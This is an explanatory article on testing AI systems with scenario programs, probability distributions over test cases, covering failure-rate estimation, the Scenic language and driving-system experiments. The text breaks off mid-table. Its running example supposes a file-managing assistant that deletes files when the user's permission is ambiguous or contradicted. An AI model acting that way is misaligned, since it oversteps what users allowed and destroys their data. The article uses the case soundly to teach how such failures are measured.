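# Writing AI test scenarios as probability distributions instead of fixed test sets

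## Fixed test sets, scenario programs and what a sample can show

Developers usually test AI systems on the same fixed list of questions, driving scenes or tasks, and score each system by the share of cases it gets right. A scenario program replaces the list with a probability distribution over test situations, defined by the program's random choices. Testers run the program to produce as many cases as they need. Researchers have built such programs for self-driving cars, for agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and for language models.

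With a fixed test set, you can report only how the system did on those cases, such as that it failed on 3 of 500. With cases sampled from a scenario program, you can estimate a failure rate, which is the probability that the system fails on a situation drawn from a stated distribution. The failure rate is more useful because it also covers cases nobody has run yet, but it is easier to misread because the same system can have a different failure rate under each distribution.

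### How a scenario program works

Suppose a language-model assistant can read and delete the files on a user's computer, and a tester wants to know how often it deletes files it should have left alone. She could write fifty deletion requests by hand, or she could write a scenario program, which is a set of rules for producing requests. The program first picks the state of the user's permission, which is clear with probability 80%, ambiguous with probability 18% and contradicted with probability 2%. (Permission is contradicted when, say, the user asks the assistant to clear out an old project folder but wrote an hour earlier that nobody should touch it.) Given that choice, the program picks the number and names of the files, the wording of the request and the rest of the conversation. It then writes out the folder and the messages in full, producing one concrete situation, called an instance.

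The random choices come from a routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed in the same version of the program gives the same instance, so a tester who finds a failure can share the whole situation with a colleague who has that version by sending only the seed.

The support of the distribution is the set of situations it gives a probability above zero. If no rule in the deletion program creates shared folders, they are outside the support, and even a million instances will not contain one.

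The choices also have to depend on one another in the right way. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, gives the example of hospital patient records. If 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, a program that treats sex and pregnancy as independent will generate pregnant men in 4.5% of its tests.

The test distribution is the distribution that tests are drawn from. The deployment distribution is the distribution of situations the system encounters in real use, which testers usually know only in part. A fixed test set also has a test distribution, though its creators seldom write it down. If all N cases have equal weight, each has a probability of 1/N and everything else has a probability of zero.

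### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out that all but the most trivial programs accept far more combinations of inputs than anyone can try, and that changing a single bit among thousands can turn an input that works into one that fails. They proposed choosing test cases in proportion to how often each kind of input occurs in use. They called the inputs and their relative frequencies the operational profile. John Musa, of AT&T Bell Laboratories, wrote an article about operational profiles in *IEEE Software* in 1993. Musa (1999) later illustrated the idea with a telephone service in which an answered voice call without a pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17, a fax call 0.15, and so on, with all the probabilities adding up to 1.

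A scenario program whose probabilities are based on actual use is an operational profile that a computer can run. Strigini and Littlewood list three ways to write down a profile: formulas for the inputs, a division of the input space into a manageable number of subsets with a probability for each, and a process that produces the cases, such as a simulator or recorded traffic. Testers can combine these methods. For example, the deletion program divides its input space into three subsets by permission and uses a random process to fill in the details within each.

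Testing a program in proportion to how it is used also helps engineers improve it, because, as Strigini and Littlewood point out, such tests tend to uncover first the defects that would cause the most frequent failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the operational profile to language models and distinguishes debug testing, which favors hard and suspicious cases in order to find faults, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use and measures how often it fails. Acceptance testing may find fewer new faults, but it gives stronger evidence about reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, compared with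 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

According to Zhao, benchmarks made of difficult, hand-picked tasks are closer to debug testing. They expose weaknesses well, but a system's failure rate on them does not indicate how often it will fail in anyone's daily use.

### What the prompts in a benchmark represent

Averaging a model's results over all the prompts in a benchmark makes sense if the prompts are a random sample from some use that people care about. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmark prompts generally aren't such a sample, because each application has its own distribution of prompts. They examined ANLI and HellaSwag, which test inference from short texts; CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions; and CNN/Daily Mail,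 which asks for summaries of news stories. They recorded how 8 to 14 models did on every prompt in each benchmark, then shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which keeps the model's average but breaks any link between one prompt and another. When they compared the original results with the shuffled ones, they found significant correlations between prompts on all four benchmarks.

Correlated prompts matter because a skill tested by many prompts counts many times in a benchmark's score. Siska and colleagues grouped prompts by which models succeeded on them. They then scored the models on one representative prompt per group, or weighted each prompt by its distance from the representative. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. They also tried 100,000 random sets of weights, which shifted scores by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on CNN/Daily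 Mail. The top two models on ANLI changed places under about half of the weightings, while CNN/Daily Mail had almost no reversals.

The random weightings are weaker evidence than they look, because weights drawn evenly from all possible weightings change a score about as much as ordinary sampling error does. If two models swap ranks half the time, ANLI's 1,200 test prompts are not enough to distinguish them. Grouping the prompts tests the effect of their mix more directly, but keeping only the representatives also shrinks the benchmark and adds noise. Because the groups are based on the models' results, they can show that a ranking depends on the mix, but not which mix is right for anyone.

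Zhao reports results from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like those on the easier test and 10% were like those on the harder one, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 59%.

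### The failure rate and the mix behind it

Suppose the file-deleting assistant fails in 0.1% of the instances with clear permission, 1% of the ambiguous ones and 20% of the contradicted ones. To get its overall failure rate, we multiply each group's share of the instances by the failure probability in that group and add the results. The table shows this calculation for the original program and for a second program with fewer contradicted instances.

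| Permission | Fails in | Share, original program | Adds to failure rate | Share, second program | Adds to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% | 81.5% | 0.08% |
| Ambiguous | 1% | 18% | 0.18% | 18% | 0.18% |
| Contradicted | 20% | 2% | 0.40% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| **Failure rate** | | | **0.66%** | | **0.36%** |

Under the original program, only one in fifty instances is contradicted, but these account for about three fifths of the failures. The second program moves 1.5 percentage points of probability from contradicted to clear instances, and the same assistant's failure rate falls by almost half.

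The failure probabilities within the groups can be reused when the groups' shares change. Strigini and Littlewood note that if a system's reliability in each mode of operation stays the same, a tester can compute its reliability in a new environment from the new shares, without running new tests. That condition can fail. "Contradicted" covers both a blunt order in the last message and a remark in an old email, so if new users produce more of the old emails, the 20% may no longer hold.

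The shares are often estimates themselves. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) also assigns a probability to each of several disjoint groups of requests, and it estimates those probabilities from a usage log. Suppose the 2% came from a log of 100 requests, two of which contained a contradiction. A 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.2% to 7%. If the share of clear requests rises or falls to compensate, the assistant's failure rate could be between about 0.3% and 1.7%. Running more tests would not narrow that range. Zhao makes the general point that more observations reduce the sampling error but do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile.

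### Estimating the rate from a sample

In practice the tester does not know the failure probabilities in advance. She draws n instances, runs the assistant on each, counts k failures and takes k/n as her estimate. This is the Monte Carlo estimate. For independent instances it is correct on average, and its standard error, the typical size of its distance from the true rate p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Since p is unknown, she uses k/n instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report a standard error with every score, and gives the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. Miller justifies this for ordinary benchmarks by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from an unseen, infinite population. A scenario program makes this assumption unnecessary because it defines the population.

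For the assistant with a failure rate of 0.66%, a sample of 100 instances has a standard error of 0.81 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. A sample of 10,000 reduces it to 0.08 points. Reducing the standard error to one tenth of the rate takes about 15,000 instances, and a failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as many.

The most likely result of 100 tests is no failures, which has a probability of 0.9934 to the power of 100, or about 52%. The standard error formula is then useless, because with k = 0 it gives an error of zero, which would imply certainty that the assistant never fails.

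When n independent tests produce no failures, the usual remedy is the rule of three, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients. The rule comes from finding the failure rate p at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

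A hundred clean tests thus show that the failure rate is probably below 3%, but 3% is more than four times the assistant's true rate. The tester needs 300 clean tests to claim a rate below 1%. Although the assistant's true rate is below 1%, it would pass all 300 tests only about 14% of the time.

Some of this is luck in which instances are drawn. A random sample of 100 contains no contradicted instances about 13% of the time. Strigini and Littlewood suggest fixing the number of tests in a small group that is likely to matter, which here would mean exactly 80 clear, 18 ambiguous and 2 contradicted instances. This lowers the chance of a clean sample only from 52% to 49%, because the sample still contains just two contradicted instances. Importance sampling, which draws failure-prone instances more often and reweights the results, can do far better.

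All these formulas assume that the instances are independent, and they can greatly understate the error when the instances are not. Miller found that on DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, a standard error that allowed for the shared passages was three times the naive one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports a similar gap on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates. For 100 problems, ten from each of ten templates, the naive standard error was about 3.4 percentage points and the measured spread was 9.2.

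The deletion program avoids this problem if it picks a conversation template afresh for every instance. The draws are then independent, and the formulas hold for the program's own distribution even if it has only ten templates. They don't hold if the tester chooses a few templates and makes many instances from each, or if she wants to draw conclusions about conversations unlike any template she wrote.

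### Replay and re-estimation

A test result can be reproducible in two senses. Replay means running the same instance again and checking whether the system behaves the same way. Re-estimation means drawing new instances from the same distribution and checking whether the failure rate is the same. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) makes this distinction for benchmarks, between running a model several times on the same questions and treating the questions as a sample from some distribution and asking how the results would vary with new ones.

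A seed makes it possible to replay an instance, but it doesn't fix the assistant's response. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so in the same situation the assistant may delete the files in one run and ask for confirmation in the next. The 20% failure rate for contradicted permission could therefore mean that the assistant always fails on a fifth of the contradicted instances, or that it fails on any contradicted instance one time in five. Re-estimating the failure rate can't distinguish these cases, because the overall rate is 0.66% in both. Replaying the instances can, and the difference matters a lot to someone trying to repair the assistant.

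Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Repeated runs on the same questions reduce only the second part. If the assistant fails at random within each of the three groups, many runs on each of 100 instances would cut the standard error from 0.81 to about 0.28 percentage points. If the same instances fail every time, further runs add no information.

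NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction in its report AI 800-3 (2026) between benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy over a wider population of similar questions. The two need different estimates of uncertainty. NIST examined this difference using 22 language models and three benchmarks, with statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty.

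The assistant's estimated failure rate varies from sample to sample. Two samples of 10,000 instances could give 0.60% and 0.75% even if neither the assistant nor the program changed. The spread can also be wider than the simple formula predicts. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty in repeated evaluations on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The ranking of the agents hardly changed.

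### Three questions for any scenario program

The same three questions apply whether the program produces traffic, game levels or conversations.

- **Coverage:** how much of the declared space, or of its probability, have the tests reached? A sample of 100 deletion requests will usually include all three states of permission. It tells the tester nothing about shared folders, which she left out of the program.
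- **Reproducibility:** can someone else replay a particular failure, and can they re-estimate the failure rate? Replay takes the seed, the version of the program and access to the same assistant. For re-estimation the seeds are unnecessary, but the distribution has to stay the same.
- **Rare failures:** how many tests does it take to measure a failure that occurs once in a thousand instances, or once in a million, and does the distribution behind that figure resemble real use? For the assistant, the answer turns mostly on whether contradicted requests make up 2% of the total or 0.5%, and the tester has to learn that from users.

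## Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes and traffic

A scenario program for the file-deleting assistant could be a page of code in any ordinary language. Traffic is harder because the objects in a scene must fit together in space. A program that placed twelve cars on a road at random positions and angles would mostly produce cars that face sideways or overlap. The scenario's author needs a short way to write "half a metre from the curb" or "within sight of the other car", and needs to know how such conditions change the probabilities.

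Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley designed Scenic for this purpose. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced the language for still scenes. A longer draft with the same title (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) extended it to moving traffic, and the final version appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. A variable can stand for a random choice and the program as a whole defines a distribution, so every Scenic program is a scenario program.

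### A short program, line by line

The program below combines several examples by Fremont and colleagues, in Scenic 3 syntax. It describes a badly parked car that pulls out as the car under test approaches. Scenic programs call the car under test `ego`.

```
 1  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 2
 3  behavior PullOut(gap):
 4      while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
 5          wait
 6      do FollowLaneBehavior(laneToFollow=ego.lane)
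 7
 8  ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior
 9  spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
10  tilt = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
11  parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
12      facing tilt relative to roadDirection,
13      with behavior PullOut(Range(10, 20))
14  require (distance from ego to parked) > 25
```

Line 1 loads a world model, a library that defines roads, cars, pedestrians and common maneuvers. The same program can run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and in others, because this world model isn't specific to one simulator.

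Line 8 creates the car under test without giving it a position. By default, the class `Car` places it at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic at that point, so even `ego = new Car` defines a distribution over scenes. In the world model that Fremont and colleagues wrote for the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the class also picks one of 13 car models with equal probability and a color according to statistics on real cars.

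Line 9 picks a random point on the part of the curb that the car under test can see, along with the direction of the road there. In line 10, `Uniform(1, -1)` picks a side and `Range(10, 20)` picks an angle, so the parked car stands 10 to 20 degrees askew to the left or right.

Line 11 leaves half a metre between the curb and the near side of the parked car. The position of the car's center then depends on the car's width, which depends on its model. Scenic works out these dependencies and sets each property after the ones it depends on. If the dependencies are circular, as when position and heading depend on each other, Scenic reports an error. Line 12 measures the angle from the direction of the road at that spot. Without the words `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure it from north.

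Lines 3 to 6 define what the parked car does over time. It waits until the car under test comes within `gap` metres, then joins its lane. Line 13 sets the gap at random between 10 and 20 metres, once for each scene. But Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* guide explains that Scenic draws random values written inside a behavior while the simulation runs, so a car can brake with a slightly different force at every time step.

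At each step, Scenic sends the actions of all the cars it controls to the simulator, which moves the world forward and returns the new positions and speeds. The program produces a starting scene and a policy, a rule that picks each car's next action from what has happened so far. The cars' paths are therefore not fixed in advance. For example, the parked car pulls out at a time that depends on how the car under test drives.

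A random variable has a single value in each scene, so if a second parked car also used `tilt`, both cars would stand at the same angle. To get two independent angles, the programmer has to write the expression in line 10 again for the second car. For a single built-in distribution, such as one `Range`, Scenic offers a shortcut called `resample`.

Authors can also build larger scenarios from small ones. Lines 9 to 14 could go into a named scenario with its own settings. A main program could then run two copies of that scenario at once, run it after another scenario, or let it interrupt another scenario. A program can pick among several scenarios at random, with a weight for each, and each scenario can have preconditions, such as requiring that the road have a shoulder for the parked car.

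### From the program to a distribution

Without the `require` statement on line 14, the probability of any run of the program would be the product of the probabilities of its random choices (or the densities, for continuous choices). According to Scenic's *Scene Generation* guide, Scenic discards every run that breaks a requirement and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they again add up to 1.

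The smallest example has two lines:

```
x = Range(0, 1)
require x > 0.5
```

The first line makes x uniform on (0, 1), with density 1 everywhere. The requirement discards half of the runs. Dividing the density of the remaining half by 0.5 gives a density of 2 on (0.5, 1), so x is now uniform on that shorter interval. In general, if R is the event that a run meets all the requirements, a scene s that meets them has the probability

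P(s | R) = P(s) / P(R),

and every other scene has probability zero. This is ordinary conditional probability.

Scenic also has soft requirements, such as `require[0.9] B`, which enforces the condition B with probability 90% and ignores it otherwise. Fremont and colleagues conclude that B then holds in at least 90% of scenes, but this depends on when Scenic decides whether to enforce it. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation* guide, Scenic decides before it samples any values, so when it enforces B, it can keep sampling until it finds a scene where B holds. If B is "a pedestrian is in view" and would hold in 1% of scenes without the requirement, it holds in 90% + 10% × 1% = 90.1% of scenes with it.

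If Scenic instead decided again whether to enforce B after every discarded run, B would hold in only about 9% of scenes. Of 1,000 runs, 900 would enforce B, and only 9 of those would survive. The other 100 would all survive, and one of them would have a pedestrian in view by chance, so B would hold in 10 of 109 scenes. The formal rules in the 2020 draft, read literally, define this distribution, because they discard the decision along with the run.

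A soft requirement also sets only a minimum for how often its condition holds. If B already holds in half of the scenes, `require[0.5] B` raises that share to 75%.

### Rejection sampling and how pruning speeds it up

Scenic draws scenes by rejection sampling. It runs the program, checks the requirements and starts again if any fails. This method samples from exactly the right distribution, but it can be slow because the average number of attempts is 1/P(R). If one run in 300 meets the requirements, a scene takes 300 attempts on average. If no run can meet them, sampling would never end, so Scenic reports an error after a set number of attempts, which was 2,000 by default in an older version. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

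Scenic avoids many failed attempts by removing impossible positions in advance, a step called pruning. The simplest kind relies on containment. A car 2 metres wide doesn't fit on the road if its center is less than a metre from the edge, so Scenic excludes that strip when placing the car's center.

When two cars must face in certain directions relative to each other, Scenic can use this to narrow down where to place them. If a scene needs an oncoming car at most 50 metres away, Scenic keeps only the stretches of road with opposing traffic within 50 metres, which rules out an isolated one-way street. Scenic can also use size. Three lanes of bumper-to-bumper traffic don't fit on a narrow road, so it keeps a narrow stretch only where another road is close enough to hold some of the cars.

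Pruning by reachability applies to moving traffic. For example, a car that travels at no more than 12 metres per second and must enter an intersection within 10 seconds has to start within 120 metres of it.

Fremont and colleagues report that these methods could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. Pruning doesn't change the distribution, because every run that starts from a pruned position would have broken a requirement.

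*Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, a 2026 paper, instead uses an approach similar to other solver-based methods, which look directly for values that satisfy all the conditions. A solver wastes fewer attempts, but the scene it finds is not necessarily a random draw with the right probability. If it isn't, the share of failures among such scenes is not a failure rate for any distribution the author wrote down.

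### Testing and repairing a car detector

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to train and test SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around the cars in an image. They wrote general Scenic programs for scenes with one to four cars and rendered the scenes in *Grand Theft Auto V*. They trained the network on 4,000 of the images and tested it on 200 new ones. They measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall, the share of real cars that the network finds.

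Precision was 83.1% on the general scenes. The researchers then generated new test sets with the time and weather held constant. Precision was 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain. Recall stayed between 92.6% and 94.3% throughout, so on rainy nights the network still found most of the cars but drew more boxes that matched no car. The experiment can't separate the effects of darkness and rain, since both changed together. Testing at midnight under a clear sky would help separate them and require changing only one setting.

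The 83.1% also depends on how often the general programs produce rain and darkness. Their default weather settings made rain less likely than sunshine, and they drew the time of day uniformly from all 24 hours. The same network would have scored lower if more of the images had shown rainy nights. For a later experiment, Fremont and colleagues doubled the general test set to 400 images and got a precision of 82.9%, close to their first estimate.

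They next tested a difficult case, in which one car partly hides another. As a baseline, they trained the network on 5,000 images from "Driving in the Matrix", a collection of screenshots taken while the game's own software drove around at random. Precision on a test set of overlapping cars was 62.8%. They then replaced 250 of the training images (5%) with images of overlapping cars generated by a short Scenic program. Precision on the overlapping test set rose to 68.9%, and performance on the ordinary screenshots stayed the same.

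These figures are averages over eight training runs, with spreads of 6.1 and 3.2 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Fremont and colleagues got clearer evidence from a related experiment, in which they replaced up to 30% of a training set of generic two-car scenes with scenes of overlapping cars. Recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1% to 90.1%, with a spread of less than two points. In both experiments, however, the same program generated the added training images and the overlapping test images. The gains were therefore measured on that program's distribution, and overlapping cars on real roads may look different.

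The last experiment with the detector began with an error in which the network drew three boxes around one car, seen from behind at a slight angle. Fremont and colleagues wrote the scene as a Scenic program, then made variants that let some features vary while holding the others fixed, and generated 150 images for each variant. If precision rises when a feature varies, its original value probably contributed to the error.

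| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and color | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position and angle, slightly | 62.8% |
| Background, car model and color | 61.3% |
| Position, with the car still close | 53.1% |
| Position and car model, with the car still close | 58.6% |
| Position and angle, freely | 67.5% |

They concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed, and that the background mattered least. The table only partly supports the last point. In the original image, one of the three boxes was right, a precision of 33.3%. Varying only the background raised precision to 50.5%, the smallest gain in the table, but when the car model and color already varied, also varying the background lowered precision from 80.3% to 61.3%. Changing one feature at a time around a single failure can miss such interactions, but varying two features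 together takes only a few more lines of code once the scene is a program.

To repair the network, Fremont and colleagues replaced 10% of its training images with scenes of a single car close to the camera. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread image, a standard way to create extra training data, precision fell to 78.7%. They suggest that the network had adapted too closely to small variations on one picture.

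### Searching for failures in CARLA

The detector experiments used still images. To test a driving system, Fremont and colleagues combined Scenic with VerifAI, a toolkit from the same research group. VerifAI runs the simulations, checks each one against a formal rule and searches for cases that break the rule, which is known as falsification.

The system under test was a simple driving agent that comes with CARLA. It plans and steers using the positions of other cars, which it gets directly from the simulator instead of from cameras. In the scenario, the agent turns right at an intersection just as its light turns green, while a crossing car runs the red light. Three things vary at random: the intersection, the crossing car's speed (5 to 12 metres per second) and the distance between the two cars when the light changes (10 to 30 metres). The rule was that the cars must always stay more than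 5 metres apart.

VerifAI gives each simulation a robustness value, which measures the margin by which the agent kept the rule and is negative if the agent broke it. For this rule, the value is essentially the smallest distance between the cars minus 5 metres. Testers can use it to distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass.

Fremont and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations on each of two CARLA maps. The agent broke the rule in about 21% of simulations on one map and 17% on the other. If the simulations were independent draws from the stated ranges, the 95% confidence intervals are about 19% to 23% and 15% to 19%, so the difference between the maps is probably real. Most failures occurred when the light changed at a distance of 15 to 25 metres. Some intersections were much harder than others. Where the roads had four lanes and the turn had a radius of about 6.5 metres, the agent and the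 crossing car often tried to merge into the same lane at the same time.

In every simulation, another driver runs a red light at a bad moment, so the percentages apply only to that rare event. They also count any approach within 5 metres, whether or not the cars collide. They can't be converted into crashes per mile without knowing how often this situation occurs on real roads.

For falsification, a Scenic program can also leave some parameters to VerifAI, which uses the results of earlier simulations to shift its sampling toward values that tend to cause failures. This finds failures faster, but the share of simulations that fail then mostly reflects how well the search worked, unless the tester reweights the results as in importance sampling.

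The same tools have worked on larger systems. Fremont and colleagues applied them to an aircraft navigation system from Boeing in a flight simulator, and to Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, in simulation and on a test track.

### How much of the distribution the author controls

Fremont and colleagues list full control over the data's distribution as one advantage of synthetic data. A Scenic programmer controls every line of the program, but the final distribution also depends on which runs the requirements discard, and this is hard to see from the code.

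Suppose a program picks a 4-metre car or a 12-metre bus with equal probability, places its center at random along a 20-metre parking bay and requires the whole vehicle to fit. The car's center can lie anywhere in a 16-metre stretch, but the bus's center has only 8 metres, so 80% of the cars and 40% of the buses meet the requirement. Buses therefore make up a third of the vehicles in the final scenes, although the program picks them half the time. Scenic's built-in rule against overlapping objects can have the same effect in crowded scenes, even if the program has no explicit requirements.

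Requirements can also change where the car under test appears. Suppose a program places it and a second car uniformly on the road, then requires the second car to be in view. A spot that overlooks twice as much road is twice as likely to meet the requirement, so busy junctions appear more often than quiet streets. Writing `new Car on visible road` instead removes this effect, because Scenic then places the second car within the visible part of the road. The two programs allow nearly the same scenes but give them different probabilities, so a system that performs poorly at junctions will have a different failure rate under each.

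The map can change the probabilities when a program chooses among events. Suppose a red-light runner has weight 2, and a jaywalker and a parked car have weight 1 each. The program then chooses the red-light runner with probability one half. On a road without a shoulder, Scenic excludes the parked car, and the red-light runner's probability rises to two thirds.

With moving traffic, the system under test can change the distribution. The statement `require eventually ego in intersection` discards every simulation in which the car under test never reaches an intersection. An overcautious car that stops short would have those runs removed from its results, so it would be tested on a different distribution from a bolder car, even with the same program. By default, Scenic also discards a simulation when a behavior's assumptions no longer hold, such as when a car that should follow a lane leaves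 the road. If a collision pushed the car off the road, the collision could disappear from the results. Testers should therefore record discarded simulations as well as failures.

Some of the filtering may happen outside the program. *Grand Theft Auto V* provides no usable road map, so Fremont and colleagues reconstructed one from an aerial picture of the game world. Errors in the map put some cars on sidewalks or medians, and the researchers removed those images by hand. Anyone re-estimating the detector's precision would have to repeat those judgments as well as run the researchers' code.

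An author can catch most of these effects in still scenes without running the system under test, by sampling a few thousand scenes and counting how often each vehicle, place and event appears. The counts show her what distribution her program produces, but not whether it resembles real traffic.

The CARLA experiment shows how much the failure rate can depend on the chosen range. If we assume for simplicity that all the failures on the first map happened when the light changed at 15 to 25 metres, which is half of the full range, then the agent failed in about 42% of the simulations within that band. The overall failure rate would then have been about 42% with a range of 15 to 25 metres, about 10% with 10 to 50 metres, and zero with 30 to 50 metres. These ranges are all equally easy to write, and the experiment provides no data on how the distance varies at real intersections. The 2020 draft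 gives the range as 10 to 20 metres and the journal version gives it as 10 to 30, so readers of the two versions would re-estimate the failure rate under different distributions.

Scenic can use distributions estimated from data. Fremont and colleagues note that a scenario's author could estimate the distance between two cars this way, but in their own experiments they cite real-world statistics only for car color. *ScenicRules* (2026), a more recent driving benchmark, also uses ranges for the car's target speed and braking force.

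Language models can now write Scenic programs, which makes it easier to produce scenarios without thinking about probabilities. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns descriptions of crashes and traffic rules into Scenic programs with random elements. A crash report can supply a realistic situation, but it doesn't show how often the same situation ends safely. Leaving an attribute out of a program, such as a car's model or color, is also a choice of distribution, because Scenic can draw the missing attribute from one, as *David vs. Goliath* (2025) notes in a comparison of models that write Scenic code.

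*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) uses a Scenic program as a query to test whether labeled sensor data from a real drive match the scenario. A match confirms that the situation occurs on real roads, but it doesn't test the probabilities in the program. Counting matches in a large, representative set of recordings could also show how often the situation occurs.

### What current versions support

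According to its release notes, Scenic 3 works in three dimensions and represents the actual shapes of objects, where earlier versions used rectangles. It accounts for objects hiding one another and accepts requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about the order of events. CARLA has its own guide to Scenic, and *VAST* (2026) connects Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system, through the AWSIM simulator. *ScenicProver* (2025) builds on Scenic to verify systems part by part.

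*VAST* also compares Scenic with OpenSCENARIO, the industry standard. The 1.x versions of OpenSCENARIO describe one concrete scenario at a time, and version 2.0 added scenarios defined by constraints. Constraints determine which situations are allowed, but not how likely each one is. Two testing tools that generate cases in different ways could therefore report different failure rates from the same file.

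Version 3 of Scenic can save a scene as a short string of bytes and restore it later. It can also save and replay whole simulations, which matters for moving traffic because a saved scene doesn't include the random values that Scenic draws during the simulation. Reusing the seed should also work, but only if the program, the map and Scenic itself all stay the same.

Re-estimation can fail across Scenic versions even when the author updates only a program's syntax. Before version 3, every object had to be visible from the car under test unless the author turned the rule off. Version 3 dropped this default, so the updated program can produce scenes that the old one never did.

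The default number of simulation attempts per starting scene also changed. If a simulation breaks a requirement, version 2 tries again from the same scene, up to 100 attempts in total, while version 3 makes one attempt and then needs a new scene. Suppose two starting scenes are equally likely, and 90% of simulations from one and 10% from the other meet the requirements. With one attempt per scene, the accepted simulations split 90 to 10, consistent with the rule of discarding and rescaling. With up to 100 attempts, nearly every scene eventually produces an accepted simulation, so the split is close to 50 to 50. If the agent fails more often from one of the two scenes, its measured failure rate changes with the version of Scenic.

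## Taking one scenario program from simulation to a test track

The failure rates from CARLA describe simulated cars on simulated roads. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures in simulation also happen to a real car. They ran the same scenario program in a simulator and at GoMentum Station, a test site for self-driving cars in Concord, California. The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's self-driving software from January 2019. The team scanned part of the site and built a digital copy of its streets for LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator.

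### The hesitating pedestrian

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, stops for a moment and then walks on. Both start from fixed positions, and the pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second. The Scenic program leaves three values to chance and draws each uniformly from a range:

- the delay between the car's start and the pedestrian's first step (7 to 15 seconds)
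- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres)
- the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds)

The safety rule required the car's center to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's center. The car's center is 2.1 metres from its front bumper but 0.95 metres from its side. At 2.5 metres, a pedestrian in front of the car is therefore about 40 centimetres from the bumper, while one beside it is about 1.5 metres from the door. This means the car can break the rule when passing beside a pedestrian without coming close to a collision.

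Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to sample 1,294 cases from the program and simulated each one. The car broke the rule in 2% of them. If the cases were independent random draws, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 2.8%. The 2% is a failure rate for one version of Apollo at one intersection in one simulator when a pedestrian hesitates in front of the car.

The track equipment influenced this distribution. The researchers first wanted the pedestrian to start walking when the car came within a set distance, but the machine that moved the dummy couldn't do that, so they used a delay instead. A distance trigger makes the pedestrian step out at the same point in the car's approach every time, whereas with a delay, the pedestrian may be a metre further across the road if the car takes a second longer to arrive. The researchers give no data on how long real pedestrians wait or hesitate.

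### Seven cases and 23 runs

Track tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to do about 25 runs. At 10 to 15 minutes per run, running all 1,294 cases would have taken more than 200 hours.

For the track tests, the researchers picked seven cases from plots of the simulation results. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed, but cases with similar settings had failed. S1 and S2 had passed, as had cases with similar settings. On the track, a pulley pulled the dummy across the road, and an operator started the pulley by hand when a countdown ended.

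| Case | Minimum distance in simulation | Track runs | Minimum distances on the track | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 |
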